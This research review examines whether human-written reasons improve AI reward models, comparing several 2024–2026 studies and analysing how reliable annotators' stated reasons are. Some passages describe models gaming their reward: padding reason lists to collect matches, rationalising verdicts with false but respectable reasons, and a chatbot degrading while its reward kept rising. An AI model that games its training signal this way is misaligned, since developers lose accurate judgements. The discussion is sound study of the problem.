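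The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 6,800 pairs of replies, with up to three justifications for each pair. One version learned to write a justification and then a sentence stating which reply was better. Another learned to write only the sentence, and a third only the number of the better reply. They tested all three versions on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers.

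| What the model learned to write | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification and verdict | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| A sentence giving the verdict | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| The number of the better reply | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Nothing (no extra training) | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out why one reply is better more effectively on its own than when it has to base its choice on people's explanations. They warn that their dataset was small and the justifications free-form, and that more data or more structured reasons could change the conclusion.

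Reasons can account for little of the 1.9-point gap between justifications and labels in the table, because the version that wrote a sentence without any reasons was already 1.6 points behind the version that wrote only a number. Most of the gap comes from maths and code. The version trained on justifications did best on hard chat, where the model has to tell a great reply from a good one, and the researchers consider this category the closest to their training data.

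Having to compare two replies in writing lowered the scores of all three versions. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on the same preferences and how strong those preferences were, scored 92.7.

### Marking a model's reasons against people's

The most detailed evidence for using reasons comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They argue that a reward model trained only on verdicts can learn to give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In one example, a user wanted adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini all chose the same reply. The experts noted that the other reply was too long and left out the product's name. o3 also found both faults, but o3-mini cited the better reply's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading,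 without checking the length of either reply.

The researchers took the reasons from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in which experts compare replies to general, coding, science and multilingual questions. GPT-5 split the experts' comments on each pair of replies into points that each made one specific criticism. It dropped vague remarks, repetitions and contradictions, and could make a loose comment more precise by adding details from the replies. The researchers checked 93 of the lists and found them faithful to the experts' comments. Each list could combine comments from several experts, so it didn't necessarily describe how any one of them had decided.

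Suppose the experts' comments on the refund case come down to three points: A offers the customer nothing, A doesn't explain the policy, and B doesn't say how to claim the credit. The reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance:

1. B is friendlier.
2. A leaves the customer with nothing.
3. B doesn't explain how to get the credit.

Another language model scores how well each of these reasons matches each of the experts' points, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one point, which prevents a broad remark such as "A is unhelpful" from counting towards several. Rationale consistency is the total score of the best set of matches, divided by the number of experts' points. Here the second and third reasons match fully and the first matches nothing, so rationale consistency is 2/3.

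For training, the researchers used a measure called average precision, which also rewards putting the matching reasons first. For each matching reason, it takes the share of reasons up to that place in the list that match. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of experts' points. The list above gets

(1/2 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.39.

If the remark about friendliness came last, the list would get (1/1 + 2/2) / 3 = 0.67.

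The final reward is the average precision if the verdict agrees with the experts' and zero if it doesn't, however good the reasons. It is also zero if none of the reasons match the experts' points, even when the verdict is right.

A weakness of average precision is that extra reasons at the end of the list never lower it, so a reward model could add ten more criticisms in case one of them matches. The researchers limited lists to five reasons when they measured consistency, but not during training.

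Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with this reward. Each model wrote eight judgements of every pair, and training made the judgements that scored above the group's average more likely. The baseline used the same training but rewarded only the right verdict. The table shows results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions.

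| Model | Rewarded for | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Verdict | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | Verdict | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

These gains are large but vary by subject. The 30B model's score on JudgeBench's coding questions rose from 76.2 to 95.2, while its score on the maths questions didn't change.

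The researchers then used each of the two 30B reward models to train a chatbot. On a creative-writing test, the chatbot scored 41.1 before this training, 62.0 after training with the verdict-only reward model, and 69.1 after training with the one that had learned from reasons. The margins of error were about two points, so the difference between the two reward models is clear. On a test of difficult general requests, the scores after training were 19.1 and 21.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

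Training only on verdicts made the reward model's reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward included reasons, consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost vanished. The scoring rules explain part of this, because GPT-5 had kept only criticisms, so praise rarely had anything to match.

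This improvement barely carried over to a new kind of task, creative writing, although learning from reasons did prevent a decline. On 207 pairs of creative writing, for which other annotators had supplied the reasons, the untrained model's consistency was 0.239. Training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.168, while training on verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.253.

The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons. This failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. Like an annotator's, a reward model's written reasons don't necessarily determine its verdict. A high consistency score therefore shows that the model can list the faults people noticed, but not that it used them to decide.

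It is also unclear how high the score should be, because two experts often notice different faults in the same reply. The best of 19 leading models reached only about 0.4, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that models still judge differently from people. Scoring one group of experts against another would show how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

### When only some pairs have reasons

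Most preference datasets contain no reasons, so developers need a way to apply what they learn from pairs with reasons to pairs without them. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with HelpSteer3. They also work at Alibaba, and published a month before the rationale-consistency study.

They first tested whether grading a model's reasons requires people's reasons. They labelled 49 model-written critiques as sound or flawed, then had language models do the same. GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels on 24 critiques when it judged the critiques directly, and on 42 when it compared each critique's main arguments with those of human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rose from 36 to 45. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the annotators had noticed things the grading models missed.

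Their reward is more lenient than the product used for rationale consistency, because a right verdict with poor reasons still earns more than a wrong one. A right verdict earns 1 point, plus a bonus if the model's main arguments agree well enough with the annotator's.

The researchers used the pairs with human reasons to train another model to predict the bonus, which it then supplied for the other pairs. They kept updating this model as the reward model's writing changed. This worked better than giving the bonus only on pairs with human reasons and rewarding only the verdict on the rest. That method did worse than ignoring the reasons, which the researchers attribute to the two kinds of reward conflicting.

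With this method, called RM-NLHF, a reward model with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks. The same model averaged 61.6% when only the bonus was removed. (The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The benefit looked larger when the reward models were used to train chatbots. Four AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with RM-NLHF in 52% of comparisons and the one trained with the verdict-only reward model in 39%. The RM-NLHF chatbot wrote shorter replies, so the judges weren't simply favouring longer ones.

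Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later repeated both methods in *EnGRICH* and found smaller benefits. They used 60,000 preference pairs, including 12,000 from HelpSteer3 with human reasons. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and Google's Gemma 3 12B.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human reasons | 61.4 | 65.2 |
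| Rewarding the verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Neither earlier method, rationale consistency or RM-NLHF, clearly beat training on verdicts alone. Rationale consistency was at a disadvantage because it needs human reasons for every pair, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. It still came close to the verdict-only model. The reasons may have made up for the missing pairs, or those pairs may have added little. Training on verdicts alone for the same 12,000 pairs would have shown which. RM-NLHF didn't have this disadvantage, since it used all 60,000 pairs. However, these tests come from a paper proposing a rival method, and they used different models from those in the original papers.

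EnGRICH itself uses human reasons to train a model that writes marking schemes. For each pair of replies, this model lists up to five points that a good judgement should cover. A second model marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's reasons. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are wrong, the mark is

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With three points covered, one missing and one wrong, the mark is 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong point lowers the mark more than a missing one. As in RM-NLHF, the mark is added as a bonus only when the verdict is right. If all eight of the reward model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, it gets one more try, with the marked points as guidance.

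EnGRICH's advantage depends on the pairs without human reasons. When the researchers used the marking schemes only on the 12,000 pairs that had reasons, Gemma's average fell from 70.3 to 67.4, the same score as with training on verdicts alone. When they stopped training the scheme-writing model once it had learned from the human reasons, the average fell to 66.7. Much of the gain from further training came from ordinary labels, because on the other 48,000 pairs the model learned to write schemes that gave higher marks to judgements with the right verdict.

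Li and colleagues also varied how many pairs had human reasons, from none to 12,000, while keeping all 60,000 labels. Qwen3's accuracy and the quality of its reasons both improved as the number rose. This is the most direct evidence that reasons can add something to a fixed set of labels. But a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, had turned the human reasons into marking schemes and produced the examples from which the second model learned to mark, so adding human reasons also added training material from Qwen3.7-Max. Having Qwen3.7-Max write schemes for the same pairs without seeing the human reasons would show how much those reasons contributed.

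### Reasons as an extra loss term

Annotators can also choose their reasons from a list, which makes the reasons easy to add to the training loss. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated off-road robot. Human annotators watched 350 pairs of clips of the robot driving to a goal, and for each pair they picked the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness".

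A small neural network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. Some versions also included a regulariser, a term that penalises very large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one moment to the next. This term uses no information from people. The researchers then trained robots on a mixture of the learned reward and a built-in reward for reaching the goal. They measured how often the robots reached the goal without a collision, and asked three people to compare the robots' paths without knowing which version had produced them. Each cell shows two figures, the first with the learned reward weighted at 0.1 and the second at 0.2.

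| What the reward model learned from | Success rate | How often people preferred its paths |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 67%, 65% | 33%, 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73%, 68% | 65%, 67% |
| Preferences and the regulariser | 75%, 82% | 68%, 82% |
| Preferences, reasons and the regulariser | 78%, 73% | 67%, 80% |

Adding reasons appeared to help a lot compared with using preferences alone, but the regulariser helped at least as much. With the regulariser in place, adding reasons raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other, and barely changed what people preferred. Part of the benefit of reasons may therefore have come from stabilising a model trained on little data, which almost any sensible extra term might do. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the regulariser is a strong alternative to their full method.

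The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit, since each success rate comes from about 30 runs in four scenes. Reasons also had little to add in this task, because the reward model already received measurements such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Someone who ticked "safe clearance" was pointing to a number the model already had. A reward model for chatbots has to learn what makes a reply concrete or sincere, so reasons could be more useful there.

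### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared a model that wrote reasons with one that wrote none, while in the 2026 work on chatbots, the baseline also wrote reasons but was rewarded only for its verdicts. The 2026 results therefore show that scoring a reward model's reasons against people's can improve its verdicts, but not that the model should write reasons at all.

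The best-supported explanation for the difference is that the 2024 model imitated reasons, while the 2026 methods used them for marking. Li and colleagues tried imitation again with newer models and more pairs. It made Qwen3 worse than it was without training. It improved Gemma, but Gemma still scored two points below the version trained on verdicts. So imitation still did poorly, even though a marking method gained from the same data. The imitation runs also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison isn't perfect.

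There are two good reasons to expect imitation to do worse. First, it gives every word of the target equal weight, so if a justification has 50 words and the verdict has one, only about 2% of what the model learns to predict is the verdict. In the 2026 methods, a wrong verdict loses the whole reward. Second, imitation teaches the model to write as briefly as annotators do. An expert who has tested some code may write only that it fails on an empty list, without describing the test. A model that copies such comments learns to report faults without checking for them, whereas a model rewarded for finding the same fault can do as much checking as it needs. This would explain why imitation did so badly on maths and code in 2024, and why rationale consistency brought such large gains on code in 2026.

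The reasons had also changed. The 2024 study used annotators' justifications nearly as written and suggested that more structure might help. For rationale consistency, GPT-5 added that structure and removed vague remarks. RM-NLHF kept the human comments unchanged but used a language model to extract the main arguments before comparing them. Nobody seems to have trained a model to imitate the cleaned-up points, which would show how much the cleaning matters.

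The datasets, models and tests differed too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had about 6,800 pairs, and Li and colleagues used almost twice as many pairs with reasons. The Qwen3 models were newer than Llama 3.1 and better at working through a problem before answering. Any of these differences could have contributed, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

### What the comparisons leave out

An experiment can show that the content of people's reasons improves a reward model only if it rules out other explanations. The extra training signal might help regardless of what the reasons contain, or a language model might supply equally good reasons for less money. The table shows how close each study came to testing these possibilities.

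| Study | Who supplied the reasons | Main baseline | Closest test of whether their content matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Annotators, in free text | Same format, labels only | A version with the verdict sentence but no reasons |
| Rationale consistency | Experts, edited by GPT-5 | Reward for the verdict only | None |
| RM-NLHF | Experts, in free text | Same method without the bonus | Marking 49 critiques with and without human reasons |
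| EnGRICH | Experts, turned into marking schemes by Qwen3.7-Max | Reward for the verdict only | A version with no human reasons |
| Robot study | Annotators, from a list | Preferences only | The regulariser on its own |

None of these comparisons included shuffled reasons, where each pair gets another pair's reasons. This test would be easy to add to the robot study. If shuffled ticks had helped as much as real ones, the reasons would have worked only as another regulariser. Shuffling is less informative when a language model marks the reasons, because comments about a refund will hardly ever match a judgement about a poem, so the reward would be close to zero. A better control there is to use reasons about the right pair that the annotator didn't write, such as those from a language model told which reply won. None of the studies trained a reward model on such reasons in place of people's.

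None of them matched the time that annotators spent, either. Suppose a label takes one minute and a written reason takes another. Annotators could then have added 12,000 more labels in the time they spent on EnGRICH's 12,000 reasons, so the fair baseline would have had 72,000 labels instead of 60,000. A fifth more labels probably wouldn't close a gap of about three points. The case for collecting reasons is weaker when a developer is starting on a new subject with 1,000 labelled pairs, because the time spent writing a reason for each pair could instead double the number of labels, and early labels usually improve a model the most.

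Comparisons with these baselines may also miss one benefit of asking for reasons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the annotators who supplied the baseline's labels also wrote justifications, as did the annotators for HelpSteer3, the source of all the reasons in the other chatbot studies. If having to give a reason made these annotators more careful, as it seems to have done for the Mechanical Turk workers who had to quote a web page, the models trained only on labels benefited too. The experiments therefore measure only the gain from training on reasons already collected. To measure the benefit of asking for reasons, a developer would need another group of annotators to judge the same pairs without explaining their choices.

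## Whether a reason must be true of the annotator to be useful

None of the methods that reward a model for matching people's reasons check whether those reasons explain the annotators' choices. A sceptic could object in three steps:

1. The reasons people state often don't describe what caused their choices.
2. A reward model trained on such reasons therefore learns something false about what people value.
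3. So developers shouldn't collect the reasons.

The evidence for step 1 is mixed, and nobody has measured how often it holds for ordinary chatbot replies. But the swapping experiments show that people can sincerely explain choices they never made, so it's reasonable to grant the sceptic that many rationales are wrong.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Even if every reason misled the reward model, asking for reasons could still improve the labels, as it seems to have done on Mechanical Turk. A developer could then train on the labels and discard the reasons. The argument therefore counts, at most, against training on reasons, and only if step 2 is true.

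### Claims about the text

Step 2 treats a reason as a report about the annotator. Many reasons are also claims about the replies, and those claims can be true regardless of what caused the annotator's choice.

In the rationale-consistency study by Wang and colleagues, experts who compared two sets of adverts complained that the rejected set broke a 100-character limit. Anyone can check this by counting. Three of its four adverts have 105, 119 and 120 characters. Even if an expert had really chosen the other set for its emoji, and noticed the lengths only when asked for a reason, those three adverts would still be too long. It would still be useful for a reward model to learn to count characters from this complaint.

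Even this check depends on interpretation, because the user had written only "count limit 100". Someone had to decide that the limit meant characters rather than words, and that hashtags counted. Without the hashtags at the end, none of the adverts is longer than 95 characters.

"I liked the tone" is a different kind of reason, because nothing in the reply could show it to be false. The table lists four reasons an annotator might offer for choosing partial credit in the refund case.

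| Reason | How to check it | If it played no part in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| "It offers a credit, which our policy allows" | Read the reply and the policy | Still true of the reply |
| "It sounds warmer" | Ask other readers | Still true if most of them agree |
| "I liked the tone" | Take the annotator's word for it | Perhaps true, but no guide to what decided the choice |
| "I chose it for the credit" | Remove the credit and see whether the annotator's choices change | False |

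The reasons used to train for rationale consistency were mostly claims about the text, because GPT-5 filtered out vague and subjective comments. In one conversation, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator preferred a reply partly because it was "less subjective", and GPT-5 discarded that remark. It kept the complaint that the other reply suggested, without evidence, that the minister Geoffrey Howe had described himself as "mesmerized" by her. The researchers classified 98.7% of the trained reward model's own reasons as citing specific evidence.

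Checking the text can confirm that a reply has a feature, but not how much the feature matters. The experts also faulted the winning adverts for leaving out the idea of playing in advance, which the user had asked for. Their list of faults doesn't explain why this one counted for less than the others. That information comes from the label, so even a complete list of true reasons can't replace the label.

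### What annotators leave unsaid

The sceptic can reply that true reasons may still mislead as a group. People tend to give reasons that are respectable and easy to put into words, and if these displace the real ones, the reward model would learn what people find easy to say.

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a tax question and picks the longer one because it is longer, but says it is more accurate. A developer who checks the facts will find one of three things:

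- The longer answer is more accurate. The stated reason is then true of the answer, and it steers the reward model towards accuracy, which the label alone couldn't distinguish from length.
- The answers are equally accurate. The developer can discard the reason and treat the label with suspicion.
- The shorter answer is more accurate. The label is then wrong by the annotator's own stated standard, and the developer can ask them to look again.

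In all three cases, the developer is better off than with the label alone. But a reward model that learns from the stated reason may no longer predict what the annotator will choose. Suppose this annotator's preferences amount to subtracting 1 point for each error and adding 1 point for every 100 extra words. If a long answer contains one error and an answer 100 words shorter contains none, the annotator will pick each half the time. A reward model that scores only accuracy, at 1 point per error, predicts a 73% chance that the annotator will pick the short answer. That prediction is wrong, though the short answer probably is better. The model therefore suits a developer who wants correct tax advice, but not one who wants to know which answers users will choose.

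Crowding out does more harm when the unstated reason is a good one. Suppose annotators prefer the partial credit largely because its apology sounds sincere, but mention only the credit because that is easier to defend. The reward model then learns a lot about credit and little about sincerity from their reasons, although customers care about both. Cleaning up the reasons could make this worse, since GPT-5 might discard "it just sounds more sincere" as vague even when an annotator writes it.

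This harm should be easiest to see in creative writing, yet the chatbot trained with the rationale-consistency reward model improved at it. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to constraints in the prompts, such as word limits and required elements. Better performance on requirements that a model can check might therefore hide worse performance on qualities such as tone.

Labels only partly prevent an annotator's stated reasons from crowding out the real ones. In the rationale-consistency method, a verdict that differs from the annotator's scores zero, so a reward model that ignored length would lose points whenever length had decided the annotator's choice. But a model that picks the longer answer and cites accuracy as its reason can get full marks, because its verdict and reason both match the annotator's. It would have learned to rationalise as the annotator did. A developer could detect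 this by padding a reply without changing its content and checking whether the verdict changes.

A generative reward model trained only on verdicts can also give respectable but empty reasons, because it still has to write reasons. In the RM-NLHF study, Wang and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for its verdicts relied more on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while one trained with human critiques more often wrote "unusable" or "incorrect". The model trained with critiques also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only model.

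People may also favour explanations that merely sound good. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied people's preferences between worked answers to reasoning questions, mostly in maths and logic. Plausibility, which they define as sounding right regardless of truth, was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, along with correctness and completeness. This is only a correlation, and language models supplied most of the ratings. Still, it suggests that annotators choosing from reasons a model has drafted for them may pick whichever sounds right.

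### Three roles for annotators

How much annotators' self-knowledge matters depends on what the developer wants from them. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority. Coyne applies these roles to annotators' judgements in general, but they are also useful for thinking about the reasons annotators give.

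Annotators who extend the designers' judgement try to answer as the designers would. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences" and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers can overrule any label or reason these annotators give. If length decided an annotator's choice but the annotator mistakenly cites accuracy, designers who want accurate answers still get a reason they endorse. The mistake matters mainly for training and supervision, because the designers won't know to warn the annotator about length.

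When annotators provide evidence on a factual question, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the developer needs the claim about the dose to be true. But how the annotators reached their answers affects how strongly their agreement supports that claim. If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If all five favour the longer answer, they will make the same mistakes, and the majority will be no more reliable than one annotator. If they say they judged accuracy and the developer believes them, the developer will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

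Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds an expression offensive. Their own reactions are then part of what the developer is measuring. If an annotator is wrong about why an expression offended them, the developer has a false record of the community's values and can't correct it by rereading the expression.

Annotators who exercise authority settle a question because they represent the public. Coyne suggests this role for deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. A false reason wouldn't invalidate these annotators' labels, just as a vote in parliament counts whatever the member's motive. But a false reason can cause problems if a developer uses it to decide new cases. Suppose the group says it rejected a reply for inaccuracy, but really disliked its politics. If the reward model then penalises inaccuracy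 elsewhere, it applies a rule that the group may never have wanted. The developer could show the annotators what the rule implies for other replies and ask whether they accept those results. If they do, they have endorsed the rule, whether or not it explains their original choice.

The authority role also makes it harder to justify discarding subjective reasons. Coyne argues that selecting annotators for agreement with the designers undermines the independence that gives them authority. Deleting a reason such as "I don't want it to talk to people like that" because nobody can verify it would undermine that independence in a similar way.

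Coyne recommends separate annotation procedures for separate qualities. A developer following this advice could check the facts when an annotator gives a reason about medication, and test annotators' self-knowledge when asking what offends them.

### Reasons written by models

Language models can also write reasons for annotators' choices. The models have no access to what the annotators were thinking, so if these reasons improve training, a reason can be useful without any human introspection.

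Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. They had small language models explain why one reply in each pair was better, then trained chatbots using DPO with an extra loss term for predicting the explanation. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those from the same model before preference training. On one dataset, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs, while DPO with explanations reached that rate with 3,000. In the main experiments, the model being trained had written the explanations itself, so the gain didn't depend on knowledge from a stronger model.

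Just and colleagues also ran the shuffling test that is missing from the studies of human reasons. A chatbot trained on reasons from the wrong pairs won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons. A chatbot trained on reasons with reversed meanings won 10% and lost 87%. The content of the reasons clearly mattered, but such extreme results suggest that bad reasons damaged the chatbots. The researchers didn't compare these chatbots with one trained without reasons, so the test can't show how much of the gain from the original reasons came from their content.

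Training on the reasons also made the chatbot's answers much shorter. The average length fell from 2,021 to 364 on one dataset and from 2,066 to 1,299 on another, even though the preferred replies in the second dataset were longer on average than the rejected ones. The researchers note that answers become much shorter when the reasons mention conciseness. Part of this is probably a useful correction, because DPO tends to exaggerate length. But it also shows how model-written reasons could override a real preference, since training on them would have taught the chatbot to leave out extra detail even if people had wanted it.

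*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used model-written reasons to train generative reward models. Gemini 3 Pro, which was told which reply had won, wrote a reference reason for most of the pairs. For HelpSteer3, which already had human comments, it combined those comments instead. The reward model earned a point only if its verdict was right and a marking model judged that it had given the main reasons in the reference. The table shows results for a 14B model on three tests, where a mismatch is a right verdict whose reasons don't fit the reference.

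| Test | Accuracy: verdict only | Accuracy: verdict and reasons | Mismatches: verdict only | Mismatches: verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| PPE Preference | 65.7% | 65.7% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

The reasons improved on all three tests, but accuracy clearly rose on only one. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the reasons in these tests, and by its own grading it had the fewest mismatches of any model. So in the two tests without human comments, a good reason is roughly one that Gemini would have given.

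Mismatches may still be a useful warning. Lai and colleagues compared two existing reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3. The mismatch rate was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. A chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward kept rising. The comparison covers only two models, which also differ in other ways, so it can't establish that poor reasons caused the failure.

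### Explaining a choice from the answer

In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for images on reasons written by a larger model, the teacher. They showed the teacher two images and the user's instruction, and told it which image people had preferred. The teacher then justified that preference by scoring each image on qualities such as how well it followed the instruction. Like people in the swapping experiments, the teacher had to explain a choice it hadn't made.

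To filter out bad reasons, the researchers showed the teacher each reason without the hint and asked which image was preferred. They kept the reason if the answer matched the human label, and about 72% passed. They describe this step as rejecting hallucinations, meaning invented details. But the prompt they give for the check includes only the instruction and the written reason, not the images, so a reason could pass even if the teacher had invented distorted lettering in the losing image. The filter tests whether a reason leads to the human's choice, which doesn't show that the reason is true of the images, let alone that it was the annotator's own.

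The resulting 8B model predicted people's preferences better than its 32B teacher on all five tests, though by only 0.1 points on one. When Wang and colleagues instead trained an 8B model directly on the teacher's output, without anchoring the reasons to people's preferences, it scored 4.7 to 17.3 points lower. This shows the combined value of the human labels and the filter, but not what the reasons added to the labels, because the researchers don't report results for the same model trained on the same labels without reasons.

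The RationalRewards paper also says its method needs 10 to 20 times less data than comparable reward models. The method started with 80,000 labelled pairs, of which about 57,600 remained after filtering. UnifiedReward used over a million pairs, which fits the claim. EditReward used 200,000, only two and a half times as many as RationalRewards started with. But EditReward covers only image editing, and RationalRewards used 30,000 pairs for that task, nearly seven times fewer. The paper attributes part of the saving to what the teacher already knew, so the extra information in a written reason doesn't account for all of it.

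### When a person's reason is worth paying for

No published experiment seems to have trained one reward model on human reasons and another on model-written reasons for the same pairs. The rationale-consistency study comes closest, but it compares finished models. Its 30B model, trained with human reasons, averaged 84.6% on two tests. *GRAM-R²* (2025), a reward model that uses self-training to avoid the cost of human rationales, averaged 83.4%. The gap is small, GRAM-R² learned from over a million examples, and the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of human reasons.

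*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) directly compares human-written and model-written reasons, but as worked examples in a prompt. With 3 to 300 examples, Anthropic's Claude models generally did better with the model-written reasons. This result may not carry over to training a reward model, and it may occur only because language models more easily follow reasons written in their own style.

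The gains from model-written reasons show that step 2 of the sceptic's argument doesn't always hold, since a reason can improve training without coming from introspection. But they don't show that the reasons were true of the annotators, or that accurate human reasons wouldn't have helped more.

If a reason is useful because anyone can check it against the text, the case for paying annotators to explain themselves is weaker, since a language model can often supply the reason more cheaply. People are harder to replace when they know something the model doesn't. An expert may have run the code or treated patients, and a developer can check what the expert says without asking whether it caused their choice. An annotator may also know what they like, but then the developer depends on the annotator's self-knowledge, which the sceptic doubts.

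### Options nobody can see

Claims about rejected options are harder to defend in this way. If the annotator says, "I thought of a full refund, but policy doesn't allow it," the developer can check the policy, but the two replies don't show whether the annotator thought of a refund. The RationalRewards filter wouldn't help either, because "I considered a refund but preferred the credit" points to the right winner even if invented.

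For learning what the annotator values, though, whether they would choose the credit over the refund matters more than whether they considered the refund. Suppose they say they considered a refund but didn't. Lowering its score is still correct if they would have rejected it, but if they would have preferred it, lowering its score teaches the reward model the opposite of what they want. The developer can find out which they prefer by asking them to compare the credit with a model-written refund reply, whether or not they had considered a refund.

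A language model can also suggest replies to compare. To see whether annotators add anything, the developer could have a model list ten possible replies to each customer, then count how many of the annotators' reported options are missing from the list. If few are missing, the developer has little reason to ask annotators for options.

Whether an annotator really thought of an option matters when the developer uses the report to decide which annotators had that option. In the earlier example, ten of 100 annotators thought of offering an exchange and all ten did, so accurate reports gave the exchange the highest score. Now suppose that half of the other 90 say they considered an exchange because they think they are supposed to. The developer would record 45 rejections that never happened, and the best-fitting score for the exchange would be ln(5.37 × 10/45) = 0.18, where 5.37 is the sum of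 the exponentials of the other three scores. The exchange would then score below both the credit and the full refund. To correct this, the developer would have to show those 45 annotators a written offer of an exchange and ask whether they prefer it to their own reply.
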